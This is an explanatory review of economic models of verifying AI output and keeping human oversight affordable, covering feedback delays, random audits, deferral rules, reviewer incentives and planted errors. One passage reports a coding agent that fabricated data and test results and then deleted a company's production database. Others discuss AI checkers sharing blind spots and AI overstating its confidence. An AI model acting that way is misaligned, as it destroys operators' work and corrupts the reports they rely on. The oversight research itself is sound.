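cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = w × D / S

Knowledge includes public science and a firm's private data. In the second formula, w is the expert's wage, D is the delay before the true outcome emerges, and S is the expert's stock of experience. Firms compare the first cost with the wage and the second with their verification budget B. A firm that counts only money would set B for a single decision at λ × p × d × L, the loss it expects to avoid by checking.

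The model's main quantities come from counting the tasks that pass each comparison. The *verifiable share* is the fraction that pass both, meaning firms can automate them and people can afford to verify the results. The *measurability gap* is the fraction of tasks that firms can automate minus the fraction that people can afford to verify. The table works through an invented example in which people can initially afford to verify half of all tasks. It assumes that feedback delays are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and are independent of how hard a task is to automate.

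| Situation | Can automate | Can verify | Verifiable share | Measurability gap | Automated but unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 50% | 15% | −20 points | 15% |
| Computing becomes very cheap | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| Experience then halves | 100% | 25% | 25% | 75 points | 75% |
| Feedback delays halve instead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0% |

At the start the gap is negative, yet firms can already automate 15% of tasks without affordable verification. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the unverified tasks, not the gap, as the source of the danger. Cheap computing raises both the share of those tasks and the verifiable share from 15% to 50%. In this model, cheaper computing alone never reduces the amount of verified work. Verification would also have to become more expensive, and Catalini and colleagues argue that it will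 because experience erodes.

### Why the model makes human review unstable

Experts learn by doing routine work, and firms that automate that work need fewer juniors. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their simplified version, experience grows with hours of practice and depreciates at a constant rate, so it settles at yearly practice divided by that rate. If people practise 1,000 hours a year and lose 10% of their experience annually, they end up with 10,000 hours. If automation leaves only 400 hours of practice a year, they end up with 4,000, and a check that cost $2 costs $5 at the same wage. Simulated practice could fill the gap, but it would cost money. The decline is gradual. After ten years, experience would still be about 6,200 hours and the check would cost $3.22, so on these invented numbers firms and training bodies would have a decade or more to respond.

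Catalini and colleagues support the argument with data on falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The data fit the argument's first step, the loss of junior jobs, but don't measure whether experienced people are getting worse at checking.

Their account of experts' pay also weakens the argument. If "verification cost disease" makes the most experienced reviewers the most expensive per check, a loss of experience makes checks cheaper. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, the fall from 10,000 to 4,000 hours lowers the cost of the $2 check to $1.26. Both claims can be true only if pay depends on how scarce experts are, not just on how much each one knows. The formula also has no detection rate, so a novice's cheap check counts as much as an expert's.

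Experts may also help automate their own work, an effect Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the firm can record the correction and train the next model on it. The cost to automate falls, and the firm may no longer need the lawyer for that task. Refusing doesn't help any one expert, since others will sell similar corrections. But the same records could also help people check the AI, since Catalini and colleagues list audited records and archives of past outcomes among the things that shorten feedback delays. The core model includes only the effect on automation, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

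Finally, they assume that AI drifts away from what people want when nobody checks it. They measure alignment, the match between the AI's behaviour and people's intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a positive gap, it settles at

T / (T + η × gap),

where T is the share of human time that goes into steering and verifying, and η is how strongly the AI drifts. With η at 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at 0.17 if T is 0.1 and at 0.5 if T is 0.5. With no human time at all, it decays to zero. This is a strong assumption. A system that nobody retrains doesn't change because nobody is watching, although it may fit a changing world less and less well.

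Catalini's laboratory at MIT lists the paper as a working paper, and Catalini and colleagues leave the full mathematics of several extensions to an updated version. Early commentators summarise the argument more than they test it. Clark (2026), in issue 447 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, calls it a fun paper and concludes from it that people will need to concentrate on monitoring and verifying machines. MIT Sloan, the business school where Catalini works, says the realistic response is to build verification into how firms use AI, with tools that monitor outputs and people who step in when needed.

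### What changes if AI does the checking

Catalini and colleagues' result that verification stays scarce follows largely from how they define it. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as running a test on a piece of code, they reclassify it as execution, so verification is always the part that still needs people. This is a reasonable way to organise the problem, but it means the model can't show how large that part will be.

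Their formula may also overstate the cost of checking when feedback is delayed. If an expert earns $100,000 a year and the outcome takes a year to emerge, one check costs $100,000 under the formula when S is 1. But one expert can be responsible for hundreds of cases at once, and the formula doesn't divide the cost among them.

If tools shorten delays or let experts check more in the same time, the cost to verify falls and the gap can close, as in the last row of the table. If some minimum human cost remains, it determines which decisions are worth checking. If that minimum is $0.50, the AI errs on 1% of decisions and reviewers catch 80% of errors, review saves the firm money whenever an uncaught error costs more than $62.50. The firm would still check a $250 insurance claim but not a $30 refund.

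Catalini and colleagues also let a firm replace the human check with an AI check when that is cheaper. The cost of the AI check falls in proportion to computing power, as does the cost of the work itself, so this brings back the constant multiple a(1 + τ), and every task eventually becomes affordable to verify. But they expect the checker to share the blind spots of the system it checks, especially if both come from similar models, so they multiply the rate of drift by a large penalty. The measured gap then closes while actual alignment gets worse. They assume this penalty rather than estimate it, so the conclusion that AI checking is dangerous depends on shared errors being common.

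Experiments on AI help with oversight give mixed results, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews some of them. When two capable models debated a question in front of a weaker judge who lacked information they had, the judge's accuracy rose from 60% to 88%, but the gains shrank or vanished in other settings. A later section covers these experiments further.

Shared blind spots also affect whether a human check is worth keeping after an AI checker. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of decisions, each error costs $100, and an AI checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to catch every kind of error, 1% of decisions still contain an error. A human check that costs $2 per decision and catches 80% of the remaining errors then prevents only $0.80 of losses per decision, so the firm drops it. Now suppose half of the AI's errors come from blind spots it shares with the checker,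 which never catches them. The checker still catches 80% of the other errors, so 3% of decisions contain an error after its check. If people can see the errors that both systems miss, the human check prevents $2.40 of losses per decision and is worth keeping. As with a handler who approves nearly every claim, the firm can tell the two cases apart only by paying people to recheck a sample.

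## Models of selective review: paying for a check only when something triggers it

In most of the models so far, a person checks either every decision or none. A firm that checks only some must choose which, and it saves the most when something cheap to observe indicates which are worth checking. Economists studied this problem for loans and insurance long before firms had AI systems to review.

### Inspecting a borrower only after a default

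In models of *costly state verification*, one party knows the truth and another can learn it only by paying for an inspection. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, used such a model to explain why most loans require a fixed repayment, even though economic theory suggested that people would write many contracts whose payments vary with circumstances. Townsend attributed this to the cost of finding out what a borrower has earned, and explained limited insurance markets and firms with few owners in the same way.

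Suppose a business will earn between $0 and $200,000, with every amount equally likely. A lender has to get back $50,000 on average, and inspecting the books costs the lender $10,000. Without inspections, the owner could always claim to have earned nothing, so nobody would lend. If the lender inspected every time, the two could agree on any division of the earnings, but they would spend $10,000 on inspection for every loan.

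A cheaper contract sets a fixed repayment, y. If the owner pays it, the lender does not inspect the books. If the owner reports earning too little to pay it, the lender inspects the books and takes everything the business earned. Owners therefore gain nothing by lying. An owner who earned 150 could claim to have earned 30, but the inspection would uncover the 150 and the lender would take it all, so paying y is better. An owner who earned 40 cannot pay y, and loses the 40 whatever they report. The repayment has to be the same for everyone who avoids inspection, because otherwise they would all report whichever earnings carried the lowest payment.

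To find y, note that the business earns less than y with probability y / 200. In that case it earns y / 2 on average, and the lender also pays for an inspection. The lender's average return must therefore satisfy

y × (1 − y / 200) + (y / 2) × (y / 200) − 10 × (y / 200) = 50.

The solution is a repayment of about 63. The lender inspects about 32% of the time, at an average cost of 3.2 instead of the 10 it would cost to inspect every time.

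Gale and Hellwig (1985) proved that no other contract with truthful reports does better if both sides care only about their average returns and the lender either always or never inspects a given report. Taking everything after a default keeps the fixed repayment low, which means fewer defaults to inspect. If the lender took only half of what a defaulting owner had earned, the repayment y would have to rise to about 75, and the lender would inspect 37% of the time.

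The table shows what happens in the same example when inspections become more expensive.

| Cost of one inspection | Repayment | How often the lender inspects | Average inspection cost | Average left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 29% | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 32% | 3.2 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 34% | 6.9 | 43.1 |
| 40 | 85.2 | 43% | 17.0 | 33.0 |

The lender inspects slightly more often as inspections get more expensive, because it must set a higher repayment to cover them and more owners fail to pay it. Once an inspection costs more than about 59, no repayment brings in 50 on average, so there is no loan. The lender can't stop inspecting and keep lending, because the loan depends on inspection. An insurer that uses AI, by contrast, can drop the check and go on settling claims.

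The contract also requires the lender to keep its promise to inspect even when inspecting is unprofitable. If the owner reports earnings of 5, an inspection costs 10 and will almost certainly confirm the report, because owners have no reason to lie. The lender would rather take the 5 and skip the inspection, but if owners expect that, they will start to lie. Townsend avoids the problem by assuming that people submit to verification and honour claims as they agreed beforehand.

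### Random audits

The lender can save more by inspecting only some of the defaults. In a simpler example, a business earns either 200 or nothing, with equal chances. If the lender inspects every reported failure, the repayment has to be 110 and inspections cost 5 on average. If the lender instead inspects each reported failure with probability m and sets a repayment of y, a successful owner who pretends to have failed keeps 200 with probability 1 − m and otherwise loses everything, while an honest one keeps 200 − y. The owner gains nothing by lying as long as m is at least y / 200. With a repayment of about 105, the lender needs to inspect only 53% of reported failures, and the average cost falls to 2.6.

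Mookherjee and Png (1989) modeled audits of people who dislike risk, covering insurance and taxation. They found that the best audits are random and that auditors should reward people they find truthful.

Random audits are cheap only if a dishonest owner has a lot to lose. If the lender could take at most 150 from a dishonest owner, it would have to inspect 71% of reported failures instead of 53%. If the most it could take were less than the repayment, the owner would gain by lying even if the lender inspected every reported failure.

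### Sending doubtful decisions to a person

Chow (1970) worked out when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should decline to answer and leave the case to someone else. The answer depends on the machine's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that it is right. In the symbols used here, a firm should send a decision to a person when

(1 − confidence) × d × L > r.

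This is the earlier break-even rule applied to one decision at a time, with 1 − confidence in place of the average error rate p. In the earlier example, with a $2 check, a $100 loss and reviewers who catch 80% of errors, the firm should review every decision with confidence below 97.5%.

Chow's rule can make review worthwhile even when checking everything would lose money, because errors are rarely spread evenly. In that example, checking everything loses money when the AI errs on 1% of decisions. Suppose the AI is 99.8% confident about nine decisions in ten and 91.8% confident about the tenth, and that both figures are accurate. The average error rate is still 1%, but reviewing only the less certain tenth costs an average of 20 cents per decision and prevents about 66 cents of losses.

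Review still becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If both error rates halve every year, the error rate on doubtful decisions falls to 4.1% after one year and 2.05% after two. By then, even these decisions are not worth a $2 check. In this example, selective review therefore outlasts full review by only a few years.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. *Learning-to-defer* methods drop this assumption. They train a model on past cases, including the decisions that people made on them, to predict when a person would do better than the AI. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat "leave it to the person" as one more answer that the model can choose. If the AI would err on 10% of some group of claims and a handler on 15%, the firm should leave those claims to the AI, even though its 90% accuracy is far below Chow's threshold. These methods need records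 of how people decided the same kinds of case, and those records go out of date when the firm replaces its model or its staff. Because the person decides instead of the AI, the methods choose who decides each case more than which AI decisions to check.

### Why audits may not deter an AI system

A borrower who lies can lose the whole business, so the lender in the earlier example could skip nearly half of its inspections and still keep every owner honest. An AI system has no wealth to forfeit. An audit can correct the error it finds, but the prospect of an audit may not prevent other errors, and without that deterrent most of the saving from random checks disappears. Reviewing a random share m of an AI's decisions saves the firm m × (p × d × L − r), so if checking everything loses money, checking a random share does too.

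An AI's stated confidence is also a weaker trigger for review than a default. In the loan contract, an owner can avoid inspection only by paying 63, so the lender can trust a payment without checking the books. Nothing comparable makes an AI's stated confidence accurate, and reviewers never see the errors it is most confident about. If a system reports 99% confidence on claims it gets right only 95% of the time, the firm skips checks that would each prevent $4 of losses on average.

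Random checks help detect this. Suppose a firm has people check 500 claims a month, chosen at random from those the AI settled with 99% confidence. At $2 each, this costs $1,000. If the 99% figure is accurate, about five of those claims are wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors should find about four. If they find twenty, the system is much less reliable than its stated confidence implies. The sample can stay the same size as the business grows, so the expense is closer to a fixed cost per system than a cost per decision. The cost per claim falls from ten cents at 10,000 claims a month to a tenth of a cent at a million.

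The threat of an audit works better when it is aimed at the company that supplies the AI. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Clause for Concern* (2025), consider a customer who pays an AI service to write code and can't see whether the service used its best model or a cheaper one. Checking whether the code compiles costs almost nothing but gives only a rough idea of its quality. For a fee, the customer can have an expert inspect the code, and can make the payment to the service depend on the result.

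The inspection fee can use up the entire net gain from careful work. In one of their examples, careful work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. Because the free signal carries no information about quality, the customer must also pay 1 for an inspection, which leaves no net gain. If the fee were any higher, the customer would be better off not buying careful work.

Random inspection reduces inspection fees, but no contract is best, because the customer can always save more by inspecting less and paying a larger bonus. Suppose a customer inspects 10% of the code and pays a $10 bonus whenever the inspection finds good work. Inspecting 1% and paying $100 gives the supplier the same average bonus for a tenth of the fees, and inspecting 0.1% and paying $1,000 cuts the fees by another factor of ten. Garbuz and colleagues point out that such payments would eventually exceed any real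 budget and put off suppliers who dislike risk.

Adding either of two realistic limits restores a best contract. Under the first, the customer can't pay the supplier more after an inspection than without one. Under the second, the customer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance, so inspecting has to be worth the fee when the time comes. In a numerical example with an inspection fee of 1, the customer's total cost is 6.6 with fixed inspection, 6.375 with random inspection under the first limit, and 6.315 with random inspection under the second. The supplier's average pay is 6 in all three cases, so random inspection saves only on fees. Average fees fall by 38% under the first limit and 48% under the second, but the total cost falls by less than 5% in both cases.

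Training is another substitute for wealth. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a trained AI that proposes an action at every step and a second layer that decides whether to carry it out or ask a person first. At the same moment, the person decides whether to trust the AI or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Each request and each act of overseeing has a fixed cost, and an unsafe action carries a large penalty. Both players receive the same reward, so the AI has a reason to ask when an action looks dangerous.

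Overman and Bayati prove that if the game can be played safely, there is a safe way to play that keeps the cost of oversight as low as possible, so neither player can lower it alone without giving up safety. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the AI cannot gain from acting more independently in a way that harms the person. This result holds almost by definition when the AI and the person have identical rewards, as they do in the paper's main experiments.

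In the first experiment, an AI has to cross a grid on which lava has appeared since its training. The AI's request for oversight and the human's act of overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, and stepping into lava carries a penalty of 50. Ignoring later steps, the pair should use oversight whenever the probability that it prevents a violation is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%, which is Chow's rule for this game. During further training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about half of the steps to 28%. The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as an instruction to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange that didn't say how much to buy or sell. On tasks held out from training, the AI asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

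But a language model played the person in that second experiment, and the designers had decided in advance which steps were risky and the size of the penalties. A deployed system would have to recognise risks that nobody had labelled. The design also relies on the AI to start every review. A person who oversees when the AI has not asked incurs the oversight cost without changing anything, so random checks can't correct an overconfident system's errors.

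### How much review a quality target requires

Chow's rule assumes that the firm counts its losses in money. A firm might instead have to meet a fixed standard of quality, set by a contract or a regulator. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, treats review as a limited budget and works out how much of it such a standard requires. In the symbols used here, reviewing a randomly chosen share m of outputs lowers the error rate from p to p × (1 − m × d). To keep it at or below a tolerated rate e, the firm needs

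m ≥ (p − e) / (p × d).

In Azevedo's example, an AI gets 55% of outputs right and reviewers catch 65% of its errors. To get 80% of outputs correct, the firm has to review at least 85% of them. It could not reach a 90% target even by reviewing everything, because reviewers would miss errors in about 16% of outputs. Azevedo concludes that a firm in this position should not delegate the task to the system as it stands.

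If an AI makes errors in 5% of decisions, the standard tolerates 2%, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the decisions they check, the formula requires review of 75% of decisions. If the AI's error rate falls to 2.5%, the required share drops to 25%, and at 2% it reaches zero. The formula doesn't include the price of a check, so competition can't lower the required share as long as someone enforces the standard.

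Azevedo also asks how a firm should divide supervised work among different kinds of task. Azevedo assumes that the burden of supervision grows with the square of the workload, so doubling the work on one kind of task quadruples the burden. The firm should then delegate the most supervised work where the AI is right about 75% of the time, because most outputs need redoing when the AI is much weaker and reviewers rarely find errors when it is much stronger. The 75% figure depends on the assumption about burden. If every check takes the same five minutes, doubling the number of checks only doubles the time, and Azevedo acknowledges that this would lead to a different rule, which selects some tasks and leaves out others.

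Successful review can also make it hard to tell how much review is still needed. In another of Azevedo's examples, an AI is right 67% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the 90% may conclude that the AI needs less review. If the firm then stops reviewing, only 67% of the work will be correct. Azevedo calls this masking, and recommends that firms record results both before and after correction. The model has been tested only in simulations built on its own assumptions and on one reconstructed software project, not on a working review team.

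### When one error leads to another

The rules above treat each decision separately, but an AI agent that works on one project for hours can build on its own mistakes. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database in July 2025 after fabricating data and test results. They trigger a human takeover based on recent errors instead of the AI's confidence.

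Yan and colleagues model errors as a Hawkes process, in which each error raises the expected rate of new errors and the effect fades with time, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. They tested this on the records of coding agents and of agents on a set of multi-step tasks. In both datasets, a model that took past errors into account predicted later ones better than a similar model without them. They describe these tests as exploratory, and the coding records used for the final comparison contained only 52 errors.

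In this model, human control has three main costs: a constant cost for as long as a person is in control, a checking cost that grows with the square of the effort, and a fee for every handover between the person and the AI. Checking makes errors less likely to cause further errors, so a check can be worth more than catching a single error. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, a similar effect depends on the share of actions left unreviewed rather than on how recently something went wrong.

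Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide when to switch control between an AI and a person in simulated projects. It did better on their combined measure of quality, risk and cost than leaving either one in charge throughout. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time in the standard case, 0.9% when errors were half as contagious, and 74% when they were one and a half times as contagious.

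Human control also became much less common as its fixed cost rose. When that cost went from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value, the person's share of time in control fell from 76% to 14% if the AI had started in control, and from nearly 100% to 19% if the person had. Higher handover fees made whoever started more likely to stay in control. A firm that begins with the AI in charge would therefore be less likely to return to human control when handovers are expensive, for example because a person needs an hour to understand what the agent has been doing.

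These figures come from a simulation with invented costs, so they indicate the direction of the effect in a real firm but not its size. The model also assumes that the supervisor learns about each error as soon as it happens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays would let errors accumulate before anyone took over, and steady supervision might then be worth more. The trigger works only if someone or something watches the agent, and the model includes no cost for watching while the AI is in control.

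## The cost of keeping reviewers attentive when AI rarely errs

Most of the models so far assume that a firm pays r for a check and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors. But a firm can't see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it has to give the reviewer an incentive to look hard. That incentive costs more when there is seldom anything to find, so the firm has to pay more to keep people checking the AI as it gets better. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper.

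### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

A small model shows the mechanism, in a form that Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, also use. The AI errs with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error, so e takes the place of d. Effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars, which means that each further bit of care is more tiring than the last. The firm can't observe e, but it learns whether the finished output is right and pays R if it is. The reviewer's expected gain is

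R × (1 − p + p × e) − e² / 2.

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate p × R and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the reviewer does best at e = p × R. A firm that wants e = 0.5 must set R at 0.5 / p. If the firm bears the whole loss from an uncaught error, this review pays for itself when that loss exceeds the amount in the table's last column.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct output | Expected pay per output | Loss that justifies review |
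|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $999,500 |

The effort costs the reviewer 12.5 cents in every row. Nearly all of the pay is rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to make the work worthwhile. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who never looks still earns $49.50 per output on average, because the AI is usually right, and reading with e = 0.5 adds only 25 cents. When the AI's error rate falls tenfold, there are a tenth as many errors to catch and the pay is ten times higher, so the loss that justifies review grows about a hundredfold. With a constant r, it would grow tenfold.

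The reviewer earns the rent because they cannot lose money. In principle, the firm could charge the reviewer $49.62 per output for the chance to earn $50. The reviewer would then gain 38 cents on each correct output and lose $49.62 on each wrong one, for an average gain of 13 cents, just above the 12.5-cent cost of the effort. Few employees would accept such terms, and Yin and colleagues rule them out by assuming that pay is never negative.

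### How far the result extends

Yin and colleagues study whether a better pay rule could avoid the problem, considering every rule that depends only on which finished outputs are correct. These include bonuses for high average accuracy, pay for agreeing with other reviewers, and spot checks on a random sample. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, expected pay per output must be at least C / p, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on the effort the firm wants. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. For any other rule of this kind, and a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the minimum grows with the logarithm of 1 / p. It still grows without limit as the AI improves, but each tenfold drop in the error rate adds the same amount instead of multiplying the minimum by ten.

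Their proof of the logarithmic minimum assumes that a single pay rule must work at every error rate. A firm that knows the error rate can pay less by tailoring the rule to it. Suppose the AI errs on 1% of outputs, and the firm pays $82 for every batch of 100 outputs with no remaining errors and nothing otherwise. The reviewer's optimal effort is again about 0.5, but the expected pay is about 50 cents per output instead of $49.75. If the AI's error rate then falls to 0.1% and the firm keeps the same rule, effort drops to about 0.07. To restore it, the firm has to pay about $824 for each error-free batch of 1,000.

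The firm could also use more information than the theorem allows. If it knows what the AI originally answered, it can pay a bounty for each error the reviewer corrects. At a 1% error rate, a $50 bounty produces e = 0.5 and costs 25 cents per output on average. That average stays the same however good the AI gets, but at a 0.1% error rate the bounty rises to $500, and the reviewer would collect it about once in 2,000 outputs. Rewards this rare and large have the same weakness as the big inspection bonuses that Garbuz and colleagues describe, which put off suppliers who dislike risk.

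### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding errors on purpose. The firm plants wrong AI answers in some items whose correct answers it already knows, and pays a bonus when the reviewer corrects one. Effort e then equals the share of planted items multiplied by the bonus. With 5% planted and a $10 bonus, e is 0.5 whatever the AI's own error rate, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents per item. If the bonus is the only cost counted, review at a 1% error rate pays for itself when an uncaught error costs more than $50, compared with $9,950 under pay per correct output.

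Planting errors to keep reviewers attentive has its own costs. Someone has to make each planted item and establish the right answer. If that costs $2 and 5% of items are planted, it adds ten cents per item reviewed. Reviewers also spend 5% of their time on items that produce no useful output, and the firm has to keep any planted errors they miss from reaching customers.

If reviewers can recognise planted items, they may save their effort for those. In Yin and colleagues' extension, effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to be planted. Effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when that estimate falls from 5% to 4%, and a reviewer who can always tell the difference does not check ordinary items at all. Yin and colleagues suggest that a firm can make planted items by altering the AI's answers, which is easy to do in quantity but may leave unnatural-looking errors, or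 by reusing real past mistakes that people have corrected, which are much harder to recognise.

However, a good AI makes few genuine mistakes. At a 0.1% error rate, a firm that wants 500 of them for its pool needs every error from 500,000 past decisions, and it can only use the errors that somebody caught. Reviewers would therefore have a strong incentive to look for familiar kinds of mistake, and perhaps a weaker one to look for new kinds.

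Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data. They estimated that it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. But the reviewers were simulated and programmed to follow the effort formula. The method kept its advantage when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designers assumed, which suggests that the formula need not be exact. These tests can't show whether real people respond to planted items this way.

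Planted errors also let a firm measure the detection rate, d, which it can't do by counting approvals. If a claims handler catches 160 of 200 planted errors, d is about 80% for errors of that kind.

### Responses other than higher pay

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational firm might do instead of paying more to keep reviewers attentive: delay adopting better AI, run the AI unreviewed and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The school produced this summary of Bastani and Cachon's research with generative AI and then edited it.

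In the small model, a firm prefers the worse AI when errors are expensive. Suppose an uncaught error costs $10,000. With an AI that errs on 10% of outputs, paying the reviewer $10 per correct output is enough to get full effort (e = 1), which catches every error. With an AI that errs on 1%, the firm's cheapest choice costs almost $100 per output in pay and losses combined, about ten times as much. The preference disappears if the firm can plant errors, because full effort then costs about a dollar in bonuses with either AI.

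Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the 1% error rate comes entirely from one tenth of the items, which the AI gets wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers know which items these are. The firm can then pay $5 per correct output on those items alone. Catching half of the errors this way costs about 48 cents per output, averaged over all outputs, compared with $49.75 when errors could be anywhere.

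Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, another edited AI-assisted summary. In the model, a tool that halves the cost of effort also halves the pay needed to motivate it. Halving the AI's error rate cancels that saving, so to keep pay from rising, tools would have to reduce the cost of effort as fast as the AI's error rate falls.

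### Why a worker may stop checking altogether

Huang and colleagues study a worker who also chooses whether to use the AI. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In their illustrative values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. Succeeding instead of failing is worth 14 to the worker, so the ten-point difference is worth 1.4. Workers who are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile therefore do the task by hand if they find it a burden of less than 1.4, and delegate it unchecked if they find it a greater burden. An increase in the burden from 1.39 to 1.41 lowers the success rate from 75% to 65%, which reduces the value of the institution's results by 2.6 and saves it about 0.4 in effort.

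A better AI can cause the same jump. If its success rate rises from 65% to 66%, the worker loses only 1.26 by delegating without a check. A worker whose burden is 1.3 now stops working by hand, so the success rate drops from 75% to 66%. This worker understands the AI perfectly, and the loss comes only from the mismatch in stakes described earlier.

The jump occurs because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate part of their work and the transition is smoother. The change from checked to unchecked delegation is gradual even in the basic model. For a worker whose burden from the task is 2.5, the best checking effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.67 at a checking skill of 0.5 to 0.37 at 0.25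 and 0.15 at 0.2, and reaches zero at about 0.18. Below that level, even a little checking burdens the worker more than it benefits them.

Huang and colleagues suggest rewarding the checking itself. If the reward covers a fifth of the worker's cost of checking, the skill level at which workers start to check falls by 20%. But the institution has to be able to see the effort. It could, for instance, log which files a reviewer opens and for how long, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

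Huang and colleagues also fit the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician was about a third faster with the AI. They infer that checking caught 9% of the AI's errors, but this estimate depends on a single case, because the clinician with AI help matched the experts in 15 cases and the AI alone in 14. They present the exercise as an illustration.

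Reviewers can stop checking abruptly as AI improves if each additional unit of effort is no more tiring than the last. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) includes this case. If each unit of effort has a burden of 1 and a benefit of 10 when the AI fails, the worker makes full effort until the AI's reliability reaches 90%, then cuts back all at once. Output can then fall even though the AI has improved.

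Time pressure has a similar effect. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited hours who wants to finish as many successful projects as possible. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, plus whatever time the worker spends reviewing. A worker with accurate beliefs stops reviewing once the AI's error rate is at or below 1 / (1 + t₀), where t₀ is the set-up time, measured in units of the reviewing time needed to catch 63% of errors. At that point, starting another project is a better use of the worker's time than checking the last one, because a failed project loses the worker only time. If the unit is an hour and set-up takes three hours, the threshold is 25%. Qi and Wang call the region below the threshold the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Regime", although in this example the AI may still fail on up to a quarter of its projects.

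A worker who underestimates how often AI errs can get less done with a better AI. In the same example, suppose the worker thinks that an AI with a 70% error rate errs 49% of the time, and that a better one with a 50% error rate errs 25% of the time. In 100 hours, the worker completes 18.3 successful projects with the weaker AI but only 16.7 with the better one, because the worker stops reviewing the better AI's work. With accurate beliefs, the worker would complete 18.8 projects with the weaker AI and 20.4 with the better one. Qi and Wang expect such mistaken beliefs to persist, partly because new models arrive within months and partly because people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice.

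Workers who underestimate the AI spend too much effort reviewing its work and finish fewer projects, but this can benefit the firm. The firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker does not, so the firm wants more care per project than the worker does. Qi and Wang find that correcting a worker's underestimate of the AI can therefore lower profit.

### Leaving the decision with a person

A firm can also motivate people by giving them authority. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person must make an effort to learn which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI may decide anyway. When the organisation needs that effort, it is more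 likely to leave the decision with the person, to invest less in the AI's reliability, or even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

In the small model from the start of this section, suppose a loan officer gains 0.6 from every sound finding that affects a decision. The officer's effort is 0.6 if the officer decides every case, but 0.06 if the AI decides and the officer's finding matters in one case out of ten. The organisation pays no bonus when it gives the officer authority, but it has to accept the officer's poor decisions along with the good ones.

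These incentives also affect who gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay a larger rent to prevent shirking. AI can then raise both workers' rents and the demand for their labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove people from such roles, and higher rents would give firms another reason to do so.

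Firms can also preserve reviewers' effort through job design, which *Toward a Bad Job Economy* studies together with AI adoption and agency costs, the costs that arise when workers' interests differ from the firm's. For example, a firm might have reviewers decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer. This would make their work on those cases easier to judge and keep them in practice.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) works out how much of that practice people need. In its model, a person's skill grows when they work on a case the AI gets wrong, and fades with each case they leave to the AI. If f is the rate of learning and g the rate of forgetting, skill holds steady only if the person works on at least this share of cases:

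g / (f × p + g).

Suppose f is ten times g. The person must work on 50% of cases when the AI errs on 10%, 91% when it errs on 1%, and 99% when it errs on 0.1%. According to the paper, a radiology department would have to have its radiologists read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI. The firm then pays for both the AI and a person to do most of the work.

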